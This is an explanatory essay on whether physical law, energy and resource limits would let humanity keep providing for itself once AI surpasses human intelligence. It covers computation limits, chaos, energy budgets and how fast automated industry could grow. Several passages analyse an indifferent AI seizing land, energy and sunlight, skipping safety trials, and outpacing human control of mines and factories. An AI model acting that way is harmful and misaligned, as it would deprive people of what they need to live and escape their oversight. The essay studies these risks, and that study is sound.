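# Whether physical limits and resource needs would leave humanity able to provide for itself after AI surpasses human intelligence

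## The argument and the terms it uses

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI): a system, or a group of systems, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Writers on the subject disagree about whether humanity could still feed, house and warm itself in a world that contained one. Some of them say yes, and rest their case on physics and resources. A machine needs power and raw materials however clever it becomes, and its cleverness does not stop wheat from growing. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

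1. Physical law binds every intelligence.
2. Growth takes matter, energy and time.
3. Land, sunlight and existing tools keep working whatever AI can do.
4. So people can go on providing for themselves.

Few people dispute the argument's first step. In a 2017 essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly listed unlimited intelligence among five assumptions for which he saw no evidence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) takes rapid self-improvement in AI far more seriously than Kelly does, but still grants that even an optimal reasoner would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". The possible ceilings it lists range from flaws in the starting AI, to the limits of silicon chips and neural networks, to the supply of stars (the solar system has only one).

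Separate papers address the second step. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate that any steady growth in energy demand eventually uses up all the energy the Earth can supply, including sunlight. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) expect heat to become the main obstacle within decades if computing keeps growing exponentially, because the Earth can absorb only a limited amount of heat.

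Defenders of the argument on internet forums about AI risk tend to make it by analogy, saying that people would live beside superintelligence as ants live beside people. Some economists defend it on the grounds that people will find paid work for as long as AI is in limited supply. Noah Smith makes a much-debated version of that case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 post that he republished in 2026, and the economics site Econlib carries a similar one. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development add that the solar system is big enough for all. Critics include AI-safety researchers, who expect a superintelligence with no interest in people to take the resources they need to live, and technologists who distrust the economics. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that his model relies on simplifications that fail in conditions far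 from those it was meant for.

### Definitions

Self-provision means people's ability to secure their own food, water, shelter, warmth and health care, by producing them or by earning the means to buy them. A subsistence farmer and a salaried nurse both provide for themselves in this sense. The farmer could lose this ability if she lost her land or water, and the nurse could lose it if employers chose to run machines instead of paying her, or if she could no longer afford food on her wage.

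Compute is computing capacity: the calculations that the available chips and power can perform in a given time. Economists who write about the far future of work mostly reason about AGI (artificial general intelligence), a weaker condition than superintelligence, and they define it in terms of compute. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, writes the total amount of any kind of work ω that people and machines complete as

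X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω) / α(ω)

Here L(ω) is the human labour that goes into the work, Q(ω) is the compute, and α(ω) is the compute needed to match one unit of human work. If α is infinite for a task, no amount of compute is enough to do it. Restrepo's economy has AGI once α is finite for every task, including physical tasks, since computers can control machinery. AGI is therefore AI that can do all the work people do, given enough compute. Some tasks might still take so much compute that people continue to do them.

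*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) instead defines AGI by cognitive work alone and assumes that machines will master physical work soon afterwards. Its production function is Y = A·F(K, L + M), where Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital, L is labour and M is the stock of AI compute and robots. Because L and M are added together, an extra robot has the same effect on output as an extra worker.

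Results about AGI may not apply to superintelligence. Restrepo models an economy in which competitive markets pay every worker and every chip for what it contributes, and Smith explicitly assumes that humans own the AI, but a superintelligence might not respect either condition.

A fixed factor is an input to production that investment cannot increase, such as land or the sunlight that falls on the Earth. Compute is scarce at any given moment, but it is not a fixed factor, because a new chip factory adds to it.

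AI had not met the condition for AGI by the autumn of 2026. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports, citing the International Energy Agency (IEA), that 93 data centres designed for AI had reached a capacity of 17 gigawatts in September, ten times as much as two years earlier. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports only initial signs of higher productivity, in some sectors.

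The shortfall in compute is easier to quantify. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a note that extends Restrepo's work, cites an estimate of about 10²² operations per second for the world's AI computers in 2025. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. By these figures, the computers were equivalent to between ten thousand and a million brains, in a world of eight billion people. This comparison is crude, since many tasks need far less calculation than a whole brain performs, and the stock of chips has grown since then.

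### What AI could do, what it would want, and what people could keep

The four steps run together matters that need separate answers.

The premises on physical law and on growth concern what a superintelligence could do. Both are plausible, but neither establishes how high the limit on its abilities is. A physical limit would protect people only if it kept AI from becoming capable enough to take or ruin what they need. Showing this requires numbers, which an appeal to physics alone does not provide.

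The premises don't cover what a superintelligence would want to take. It might be able to strip the Earth of resources but not want to, because it values people or can get resources more easily elsewhere. It might also be an indifferent AI, meaning one that gives human welfare no weight. Such an AI would bear people no ill will, but it would have no reason to avoid harming them when it took resources.

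The third premise, about what people could keep, is true if it means that land, sunlight and tools will still work after superintelligence arrives. A tractor will run as well as before, and a field will yield as much under the same sun. The premise is doubtful if it means that people will still have the use of these things, because a farmer might no longer own the field, be able to afford diesel and spare parts, or receive the same sunlight. The conclusion follows only if people also keep that use, a further premise that the argument usually leaves out. Most of the serious disagreement is about this missing premise.

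People could lose the means to provide for themselves even if nothing were seized. Landowners might legally sell farmland to data-centre companies at prices no farmer could match. An AI that had no use for anything people own could still warm the planet with its waste heat, since nearly all energy used on Earth ends up as heat. Conversely, an AI that could take farmland and would gain from doing so might leave it alone because its makers had given it a reason to.

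### The quantities of power involved

Many calculations on either side compare a few power figures. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts and a terawatt (TW) is a trillion. The figure for world energy comes from the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) and the one for data centres comes from the IEA. Both publish yearly totals. The table shows average power, which is the yearly total divided by the length of a year.

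| Quantity | Average power | Compared with human metabolism | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun's total output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | 480 trillion times | Standard astronomical value |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 174,000 TW | 220,000 times | 1,361 watts per square metre across the Earth's disc, above the atmosphere |
| World energy supply, 2025 | 19 TW | 24 times | Energy Institute: just over 600 exajoules |
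| Metabolism of 8 billion people | 800 GW | 1 | About 100 watts each |
| Data centres, 2025 | 55 GW | 0.07 times | IEA: 485 terawatt-hours |

The metabolic figure is a minimum. A hundred watts, or roughly 2,100 kilocalories a day, covers only the energy a body burns. It leaves out the sunlight crops need to store that energy, along with fertiliser, transport, heating and hospitals. The gap between 800 GW and 19 TW gives some idea of how much energy people now use beyond food.

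Data centres are still small on this scale. They used 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. Asianet Newsable reports that the agency, in its autumn 2026 outlook, projected their consumption would reach 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 114 GW on average. Larger numbers in the press usually refer to capacity. For instance, the 120 GW that the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber gives in *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* is what the world's data centres could draw at full load.

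The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. People who say the solar system is big enough for everyone have this ratio in mind.

### Scarcity cuts both ways

The premise that growth takes matter, energy and time relies on scarcity to hold AI back, but any resource scarce enough to slow an AI down is also worth competing for. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes several ceilings, including one where even the best possible chips and algorithms yield only so much intelligence per unit of resource. An AI at that ceiling could become more intelligent only by acquiring more resources. Because expansion to other stars is slow, the limit would make nearby matter and sunlight more valuable to the AI, including some that people need to live.

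So it matters which input runs short. Smith separates constraints that apply only to AI from constraints that AI and people share. Compute constrains only AI, because human brains and muscles use none. When chips are short, their owners put them to the most valuable uses and leave other work to people, even work the chips could do better. Energy is a shared constraint. Smith concedes that if more energy were all it took to make more compute, it could be profitable to starve people to run more AI. His precedent is the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and nearby households sometimes go short. He wants legal limits on how much land and energy data centres can use.

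Smith doubts that things would go so far. He thinks governments would probably intervene, and that chips are hard to make for reasons other than energy prices, which have changed little while the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years. This is decent evidence about today's chip industry, but weaker evidence about an economy in which AI designs and builds the factories.

The formal models divide in the same way, and whether a limit helps workers depends on which resource is limited. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, physical tasks such as handling objects need very large amounts of compute. If compute stays bounded, people keep those tasks indefinitely and labour keeps a share of national income. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) instead models a shortage of a fixed factor such as minerals, which can lead to stagnation and a collapse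 of wages. Restrepo argues that workers could always retreat to a "no-AGI zone" and produce as they did before, provided compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, though he expects AGI to enlarge the supply of land and energy too.

Energy is the shared input that is easiest to calculate. Nachtrieb and Smith say that AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3 to 15 per cent a year. If all energy use grew from today's 19 TW at 3 per cent a year, it would take about 310 years to equal the sunlight reaching Earth, or about 65 years at 15 per cent. Nobody has shown that growth of 15 per cent could last that long. But an AI economy near that limit would compete with crops for light, and Zhu and Zhu's limit on heat would affect people as well as machines, probably sooner.

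Both kinds of scarcity are already visible on a small scale. The IEA expects a current shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to last until at least the end of 2027. This shortage slows data centres but does not harm farmers. The agency also describes a scramble for electricity and grid connections, whose effect on other people depends on the local system. New demand can raise prices where supply is tight, and can lower them where there is spare capacity, by spreading the fixed costs of power stations and grids over more customers. In both cases the bidders are companies, which have to answer to regulators and neighbours.

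## What physical law forbids any intelligence to do

Physical law limits how little energy a computation can use, how much a piece of matter can compute and how quickly signals can cross a machine. It also limits knowledge, because thinking cannot replace a measurement that nobody has made.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases one bit of information, resetting a 0 or a 1 to a fixed value whatever it was before:

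E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature (300 kelvin), the bound is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that the bound exists because the information in a bit has to go somewhere. If it leaves the computer's memory for good, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

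Experimenters have confirmed Landauer's bound several times since 2012. In *Information and thermodynamics* (2015), Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto made a one-bit memory from a single particle in a trap with two resting places. The heat approached Landauer's value as they erased the bit more slowly. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) extended the test to tiny magnets that could serve in practical devices. Faster erasure takes more work. In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026), Barros, Whitelam and colleagues used a tiny vibrating beam that comes within 1 per cent of the bound when erasure is slow. When the erasure time τ is long compared with the beam's settling time, the work is kT(ln 2 + B/τ), where B depends on the device. With their value of B, an erasure that lasts ten of the beam's vibrations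 takes about 60 per cent more work than the minimum.

The bound applies only to erasure. Lloyd notes that a step that can be run backwards, such as turning every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0, need not give off any heat, and that Charles Bennett showed in 1973 how to build any computation from such steps. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which moving electric charge without erasing information gave off much less than kT ln 2. Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, considers this "reversible computing" the only unconventional approach that could take digital chips far past their usual thermal limits. However, reversible circuits save the most energy when they run slowly, and any machine that corrects its errors has to erase them, which gives off at least the heat Landauer's bound requires.

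Today's chips give off a few thousand times the minimum heat for each logical operation, according to Scientific American's *‘Momentum Computing’ Pushes Technology’s Thermodynamic Limits*, while *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a range of a thousand to a million times the minimum for each switch. Arithmetic takes many switches, and moving data between chips uses even more energy.

In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) gave a central estimate that conventional chips could become about 200 times more energy-efficient than those of the time. They added up the least energy needed to switch transistors reliably, charge the wires between them and make up for leaking current. The efficiency of graphics processors has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 200-fold gain would take about twenty years. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power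 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) leaves less room for improvement, putting the floor at about 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, close to what chips already achieve. It cites Ho and colleagues among its sources, but their figure for simple 4-bit operations is nearly 500 times lower.

The human brain gives some idea of what a small power budget can do. It runs on about 20 watts, and at Landauer's bound this would pay for

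20 ÷ (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second.

*Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) cites an estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that rate, the brain appears to use 7,000 times the minimum energy that physical law requires.

| Event | Energy in joules | Multiple of Landauer's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at 300 kelvin | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
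| One brain operation, at 10¹⁸ per second | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 7,000 |
| One 4-bit operation at Ho and colleagues' limit | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 74,000 |
| One 16-bit operation on a modern chip | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 52 million |
| Sending one bit off a chip | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ | 350 million to 3.5 billion |

However, a bit erasure and a brain operation are different units. Ho and colleagues estimate that even an excellent chip must switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for one 4-bit operation. If a brain operation erases a similar number of bits, the brain uses only about 2 to 230 times the minimum energy. With the lower estimate of 10¹⁶ operations per second that Restrepo cites, both multiples are a hundred times larger. We can't determine from these figures how efficient the brain is.

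Machines don't need to be more efficient than the brain, because they can draw far more than its 20 watts. At the brain's efficiency, the 17 gigawatts used by today's AI data centres would power the equivalent of 850 million brains.

### The most a kilogram could compute

Lloyd, who works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated the fastest computer that physics would permit with one kilogram of matter. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to move from one distinguishable state to another, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds). It can therefore perform at most

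2E/πħ

operations per second. By Einstein's E = mc², a kilogram holds 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors slows each of them down and leaves the total unchanged. In a volume of one litre, the computer could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

Nobody expects to build Lloyd's computer. Its matter would have to become radiation at nearly 600 million degrees, and Lloyd compares the contents of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Removing its errors alone would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives limits that are a thousand times tighter for parallel computing and a billion times tighter for serial computing.

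Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is more useful. If each of the roughly 10²⁵ atomic nuclei in a kilogram stored one bit, and each bit could change 10¹⁵ times a second, the total would be about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, compared with about 10²² for all the world's AI computers in 2025. Even this design has severe engineering problems, such as getting data in and out, and real machines may never come close to the estimate. But a one-kilogram machine that fell short by a factor of a trillion would still be a million times as powerful as all of those computers combined.

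*On Eating the Sun* argues that because Lloyd's limit is proportional to mass, advanced AI will eventually dismantle the Sun for material, probably within 10,000 years.

The speed of light limits how large a computer can be and still work as a unit. No signal can travel faster than 300,000 kilometres per second. Light covers only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. It takes 67 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth, eight minutes to reach the Sun and over four years to reach the next star. The parts of an AI spread across the solar system would have to act independently for minutes or hours at a time. On Earth the delay hardly matters. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres per second and take 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a computer the size of Ireland could have about the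 same internal delay as a human brain.

### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that chaos puts a ceiling on skill however intelligent the player. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, imagines a ball bouncing without friction among three round bumpers of radius R, which stand a distance L apart. Suppose the ball's path is uncertain by a small distance d. Because the bumper is curved, the ball's direction after the bounce is uncertain by an angle of at least 2d/R. By the time the ball reaches the next bumper, its position is uncertain by at least 2L/R times the original distance. After N bounces the uncertainty is at least

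(2L/R)ᴺ × d

With R = 2 centimetres and L = 5 centimetres, the uncertainty grows fivefold at every bounce. An initial uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the width of an atom, becomes 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, which is more than the radius of a bumper. Nobody could then tell whether the ball would hit the next bumper or miss it.

Heninger treats the width of an atom as the finest precision possible, which is too strict. Quantum mechanics alone would allow the centre of an 80-gram ball to be located to within about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, enough to predict about 22 bounces. This correction barely weakens his argument, since measuring ten million times more finely lets one predict only ten more bounces.

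The same arithmetic limits weather forecasts. Heninger and Johnson write in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that after about ten days, detailed simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on past climate records. A superintelligence with better instruments might extend that limit by some days, but it could not predict whether it will rain on a given field next year. It could still predict averages, which are almost all a farmer needs to decide what to plant.

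Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might also make people harder to manipulate, but this seems a weak defence. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) calls the claim that human behaviour is completely unpredictable "clearly false". An AI that wanted to buy a farm would need to predict only the price at which the owner would sell, not her every thought.

### Problems too large to search

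Some problems are hard even for a reasoner that has all the facts. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that P ≠ NP, which would mean that for some problems, solutions are easy to check but no general method finds them quickly. Raye observes in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that this limit would apply to every possible reasoner, and that practical tasks like scheduling and planning involve searches of this kind.

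Suppose a problem with n parts takes 2ⁿ steps to solve by trying every combination. In a year, computers performing 10²² operations per second could solve a problem with up to 98 parts. Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter, at a million trillion times their speed, could solve one with up to 157.

These limits apply to finding exact answers in the hardest cases. Airlines schedule their crews without finding the best possible schedule, because a good one is enough. Similarly, no computer could work through every possible game of Go, but programs have played it better than any human for years.

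### Experiments that take time

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that nobody could learn how the body ages by reading all the existing literature and thinking hard about it, because the literature doesn't contain the answer. Researchers have to run experiments, which can't go faster than the cells grow. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. He thinks simulation helps only up to a point. A model runs faster than the real thing because it leaves something out, and people must test the model against reality to find out whether the omission matters.

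Kelly accepts that AI will greatly speed up discovery but rejects the idea that discovery will be instant. His argument holds for problems where the missing fact takes a fixed time to appear. If a treatment needs three five-year trials, each designed from the results of the last, the answer takes fifteen years however many scientists work on it. The argument is weaker where researchers already had the facts and failed to use them.

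Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between Kelly's and the one Kelly attacks. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, lists five things that limit the returns to intelligence:

- the speed of the outside world, including cells, animals, machinery and people
- the need for data
- intrinsic complexity, including chaos
- constraints from humans, such as laws and habits
- physical laws

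Amodei regards physical laws as absolute but expects intelligence to find ways around many of the other obstacles, given time. Particle physicists lack data, for example, but smarter ones might build the next accelerator sooner. His best evidence is CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use to edit genes. Amodei guesses that a much larger number of talented researchers could make discoveries this important at least ten times as often. But CRISPR is one well-chosen case, and the delay in recognizing its use does not show how many other such discoveries remain to be made.

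Amodei's essay also describes a fairly modest AI, with millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner working at 10 to 100 times human speed. A commenter in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that he gives no reason for progress to stop near the level of the best humans. Amodei expects AI to keep improving, but with diminishing returns as other factors limit it. A more capable system would still have to wait for cells to grow, though it might need fewer experiments.

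One item on Amodei's list depends on what the AI wants, since an AI that cares about people will respect the law and wait for clinical trials, while an indifferent AI has no such reason to wait. In a forum debate about Heninger's article, one participant notes that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days but may take a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it. Much of that time is spent checking that the vaccine is safe, which an AI that didn't care about harming people could skip. Kelly's argument is therefore less reassuring about an indifferent AI than about a well-meaning one, although both would have to test whether their inventions worked.

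### Control without prediction

That debate, on the forum LessWrong under the title *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, produced the main objection to arguments from chaos. Several participants accept Heninger's arithmetic but deny that it limits skill, because a player can control a ball whose path nobody could forecast. Suppose a camera measures the ball's position to within 0.1 millimetres after each bounce, and a magnet corrects its course. The error grows to 0.5 millimetres by the next bumper, but the camera then measures again, so the error never gets any larger, however long the game lasts. Experimental fusion reactors work on the same principle, using fast magnetic controls to hold extremely chaotic hot gas in place.

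Heninger concedes that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that returns it to them. A player who cared only about the score could also open the machine and change the number. Hard searches can sometimes be avoided too. A thief who can't guess a password might talk someone into revealing it.

A chaotic system can be controlled only while the controller stays in contact with it, according to a participant in the discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay. Another adds that opponents who are closer to the system and react faster can cancel a distant controller's nudges, even if they are much less intelligent. Control also requires equipment, so a superintelligence without cameras, magnets or anyone to operate them for it could not control the pinball's path.

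### How much room there is above people

Together these limits rule out omniscience and unlimited power, but none of them is near the human level. It would be a strange coincidence if human intelligence were already the maximum, as Kelly suggests it might be, because a human brain has to fit through a birth canal, run on 20 watts and send its signals at one three-millionth of the speed of light.

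Energy limits rule out some of the more ambitious visions of AI. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay imagines an AI equal to ten trillion clever people, each thinking at 100 times human speed. At the brain's efficiency, this would take 20,000 terawatts, a thousand times the world's present energy supply. But competing with humanity would take far less. Ten billion such minds running at ordinary human speed would outnumber living people and, at the same efficiency, need 200 gigawatts, about 1 per cent of the present supply.

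A sceptic in the pinball debate makes a better case for human safety, using Go. Even a perfect player will lose to an average one who starts with enough extra stones, so intelligence can't make up for every disadvantage in resources. People start with the advantage in resources because they own the mines, factories and power stations. The reply was that people are giving that advantage away, because AI is more useful to them with access to money, laboratories and machinery. How long people would keep the rest of that advantage depends on how quickly machines could build more mines, factories and power stations of their own.

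## How quickly machines could build more machines

Machines already do much of the work of making machines, but people still have a hand in every stage. To expand without them, an AI economy would have to run the whole production loop by itself:

1. Mines and wells yield ore, quartz and fuel.
2. Smelters and refineries turn these into steel, copper, aluminium and pure silicon.
3. Factories make chips, motors, solar panels, turbines and machine tools.
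4. Excavators, cranes and robots put up power plants, data centres and more factories.
5. The power plants run the chips, the chips control the robots, and the robots repair what breaks and dig more ore.

The stock of equipment grows if machines build new equipment faster than the old equipment wears out. How fast it grows depends on how long equipment takes to build and how much of the output is used to make more equipment.

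Little of what the economy produces today goes into expanding production. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that people consume about four-fifths of output and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An extra factory is of little use without extra workers, who can't be manufactured. Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that AI and robots would remove this limit.

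His longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, examines which human jobs remain in the loop. He sorted the tasks of the American occupations that an economy devoted to making machines would need. More than half were either unnecessary in such an economy or could be done remotely, and so by a sufficiently capable AI without a body. Another 6 per cent involved operating machines such as trucks and cranes, 8 per cent involved inspecting and measuring, and the remaining 33 per cent required movement and manual dexterity. About half of this manual work takes place in factories, a third is outdoors, and the rest is maintenance and repair, which Binder considers particularly hard to automate because every breakdown is different and often happens in a cramped space. Waiters, teachers and lawyers hardly appear on the list, so the loop could close even if AI never learned to do their jobs.

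Permits and equipment backlogs add delays. A company may need approval before it digs a mine or strings a power line, and may then wait years for a transformer or a turbine. In his faster scenarios, Binder assumes that AI eliminates all regulatory delay. He also leaves out the backlogs, arguing that they reflect the length of the queue rather than the time it takes to build a transformer. Leaving them out is reasonable once the economy has had time to build more transformer factories, but less so for the first few years, when a data centre may have to wait for a transformer before it can use any power.

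### The bottlenecks of 2026

Robots are still scarce. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, compared with 570,000 robotic arms. Humanoid output was doubling every six months, but from a small base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Output of arms, a much older product, was doubling about every eight years.

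The tightest constraint on building humanoid robots is a part called a reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast spin into enough force to lift a limb. The design that Denain and Rivière priced needs six planetary reducers. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry bought any. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at the quickest, and two years or more in most Western countries.

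Denain and Rivière think that if robots became capable of most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand for them was almost unlimited, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The higher range would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, gives a far higher figure of a billion a year within five years, based on converting car plants that handle a similar quantity of material. But the tonnage a car plant handles is a poor guide to how many reducers, the gear units in robot joints, could be supplied.

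The world has about 3.6 billion workers. Even at 10 million robots a year, with each robot working around the clock and replacing four people, replacing every worker would take 90 years. To go faster, robots would have to build robot factories, a possibility that Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out.

All this assumes there is a robot worth mass-producing. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, existing supply chains could support tens or hundreds of thousands of humanoid robots, but even the most successful companies have deployed only a handful, in carefully controlled pilot projects.

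Chips are the other obvious shortage. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate published by the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee discuss the strain that AI companies already put on TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The IEA reports that memory chips and grid connections are also in short supply.

AI data centre capacity has still grown quickly, with the recent tenfold rise equal to a doubling about every seven months. Builders could expand this fast because they used chip factories, power stations and construction firms that already served other customers. Once AI data centres use a large share of these suppliers' output, their capacity can grow only as fast as that output does.

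### How fast an automated industry could double

In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates this speed by computing the fastest rate at which US industries as a whole could grow if they reinvested everything they made. He uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann and the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from all the others. Companion tables show how much equipment each industry uses and how quickly that equipment wears out. If the growth rate is g per year, output doubles every 0.693/g years.

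Binder keeps today's production methods but replaces human workers with robots and chips. He prices a robot's body at $30,000, so a robot working around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour would pay for its body in about six weeks. The table shows his doubling times in years, with each row adding a complication to those above it.

| What the estimate includes | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night |
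|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and chips | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Binder may underestimate the cost of chips. He assumes that 10¹⁵ operations per second can match a human brain, which puts the computing hardware for one worker at about $3,300. Restrepo cites estimates 10 to 1,000 times higher. When Binder raises the cost of both robots and computing tenfold, the doubling time increases from 1.2 years to 2.1. But at the top of Restrepo's range, the hardware for each worker would cost over $3 million, and growth would be much slower until chips became cheaper.

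Raw materials have only a modest effect on growth, since mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output. Oil is the exception, because building an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of what remains. With plants running day and night, and ignoring construction delays, an economy running on nuclear power would double every 1.4 years and one running on solar panels and batteries every 1.5 years, compared with 0.9 years for one that could keep burning fossil fuels. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objects that the solar case includes only four hours of battery storage, which is too little for a reliable supply. Adding batteries would slow growth, because the same output would require more equipment.

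The table describes an economy that already consists mostly of construction, metalworking and machine-building. The real one makes mainly consumer goods and services, and would have to change. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* begins with a simplified version of this transition. Suppose that investors put a share s of national income each year into an automated sector, which reinvests all its own output and grows at rate g, and that every dollar of yearly output requires v dollars of equipment. The sector will match the old economy after

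T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/s) years.

The share invested, s, has a weak effect because it enters the formula through a logarithm. Binder gets about five years if s is 13 per cent, roughly what Americans now invest in buildings and equipment, and about twelve years if it is 0.1 per cent. When he models the transition industry by industry, keeping consumption at or above its present level, energy supply takes four to five years to double. The second doubling takes a little over two years because the economy is by then making the right things.

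Binder also thinks that his one-year doubling time is too long. Factories without people need no offices or payroll departments, and an economy that doubles every year has no reason to build machines that last thirty years. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he finds that American methods from 1947 often use less equipment per tonne of output than modern ones, since wages were lower and firms used more workers. Robots would make those methods attractive again. Combining such changes, he estimates doubling times of four to eight months without any new technology, though he says several of the adjustments are rough. The delays also matter more at this speed, since a factory that takes a year to build ties up materials while the rest of the economy doubles.

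Growth theory provides a separate argument for fast growth. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* starts from the idea that doubling the number of workers and machines would double output even without new inventions. The larger economy also produces more inventions, so output more than doubles. Today the supply of workers doesn't rise with output. If the economy could use its output to add AI workers, each round of growth would make the next one faster. The full paper, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), defines explosive growth as 30 per cent a year, a doubling every 2.6 years. It considers high confidence in this prediction unwarranted, because the prediction takes economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

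The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research, while automating research alone might not. Binder reports that his doubling time is also in line with a 2025 estimate by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all these calculations begin with machines that can do all the work and leave open whether or when such machines will exist. One reader made this point when reposting Forethought's podcast interview with Binder, Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), arguing that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

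### The case for decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, much as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

Self-driving cars are one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main examples. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. A car has to learn on real roads, where mistakes kill people, so developers could extend their tests only gradually, over more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. They conclude that institutions adopt AI slowly where errors could do serious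 harm, and that institutions are right to do so.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users set the pace of AI adoption, and that hospitals and courts are among the most cautious. Doctors began consulting ChatGPT on their own while hospitals were still deliberating over official prediction tools. The paper cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors said they had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It also argues that self-driving cars took twenty years because their software required so much data. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so better software may require less.

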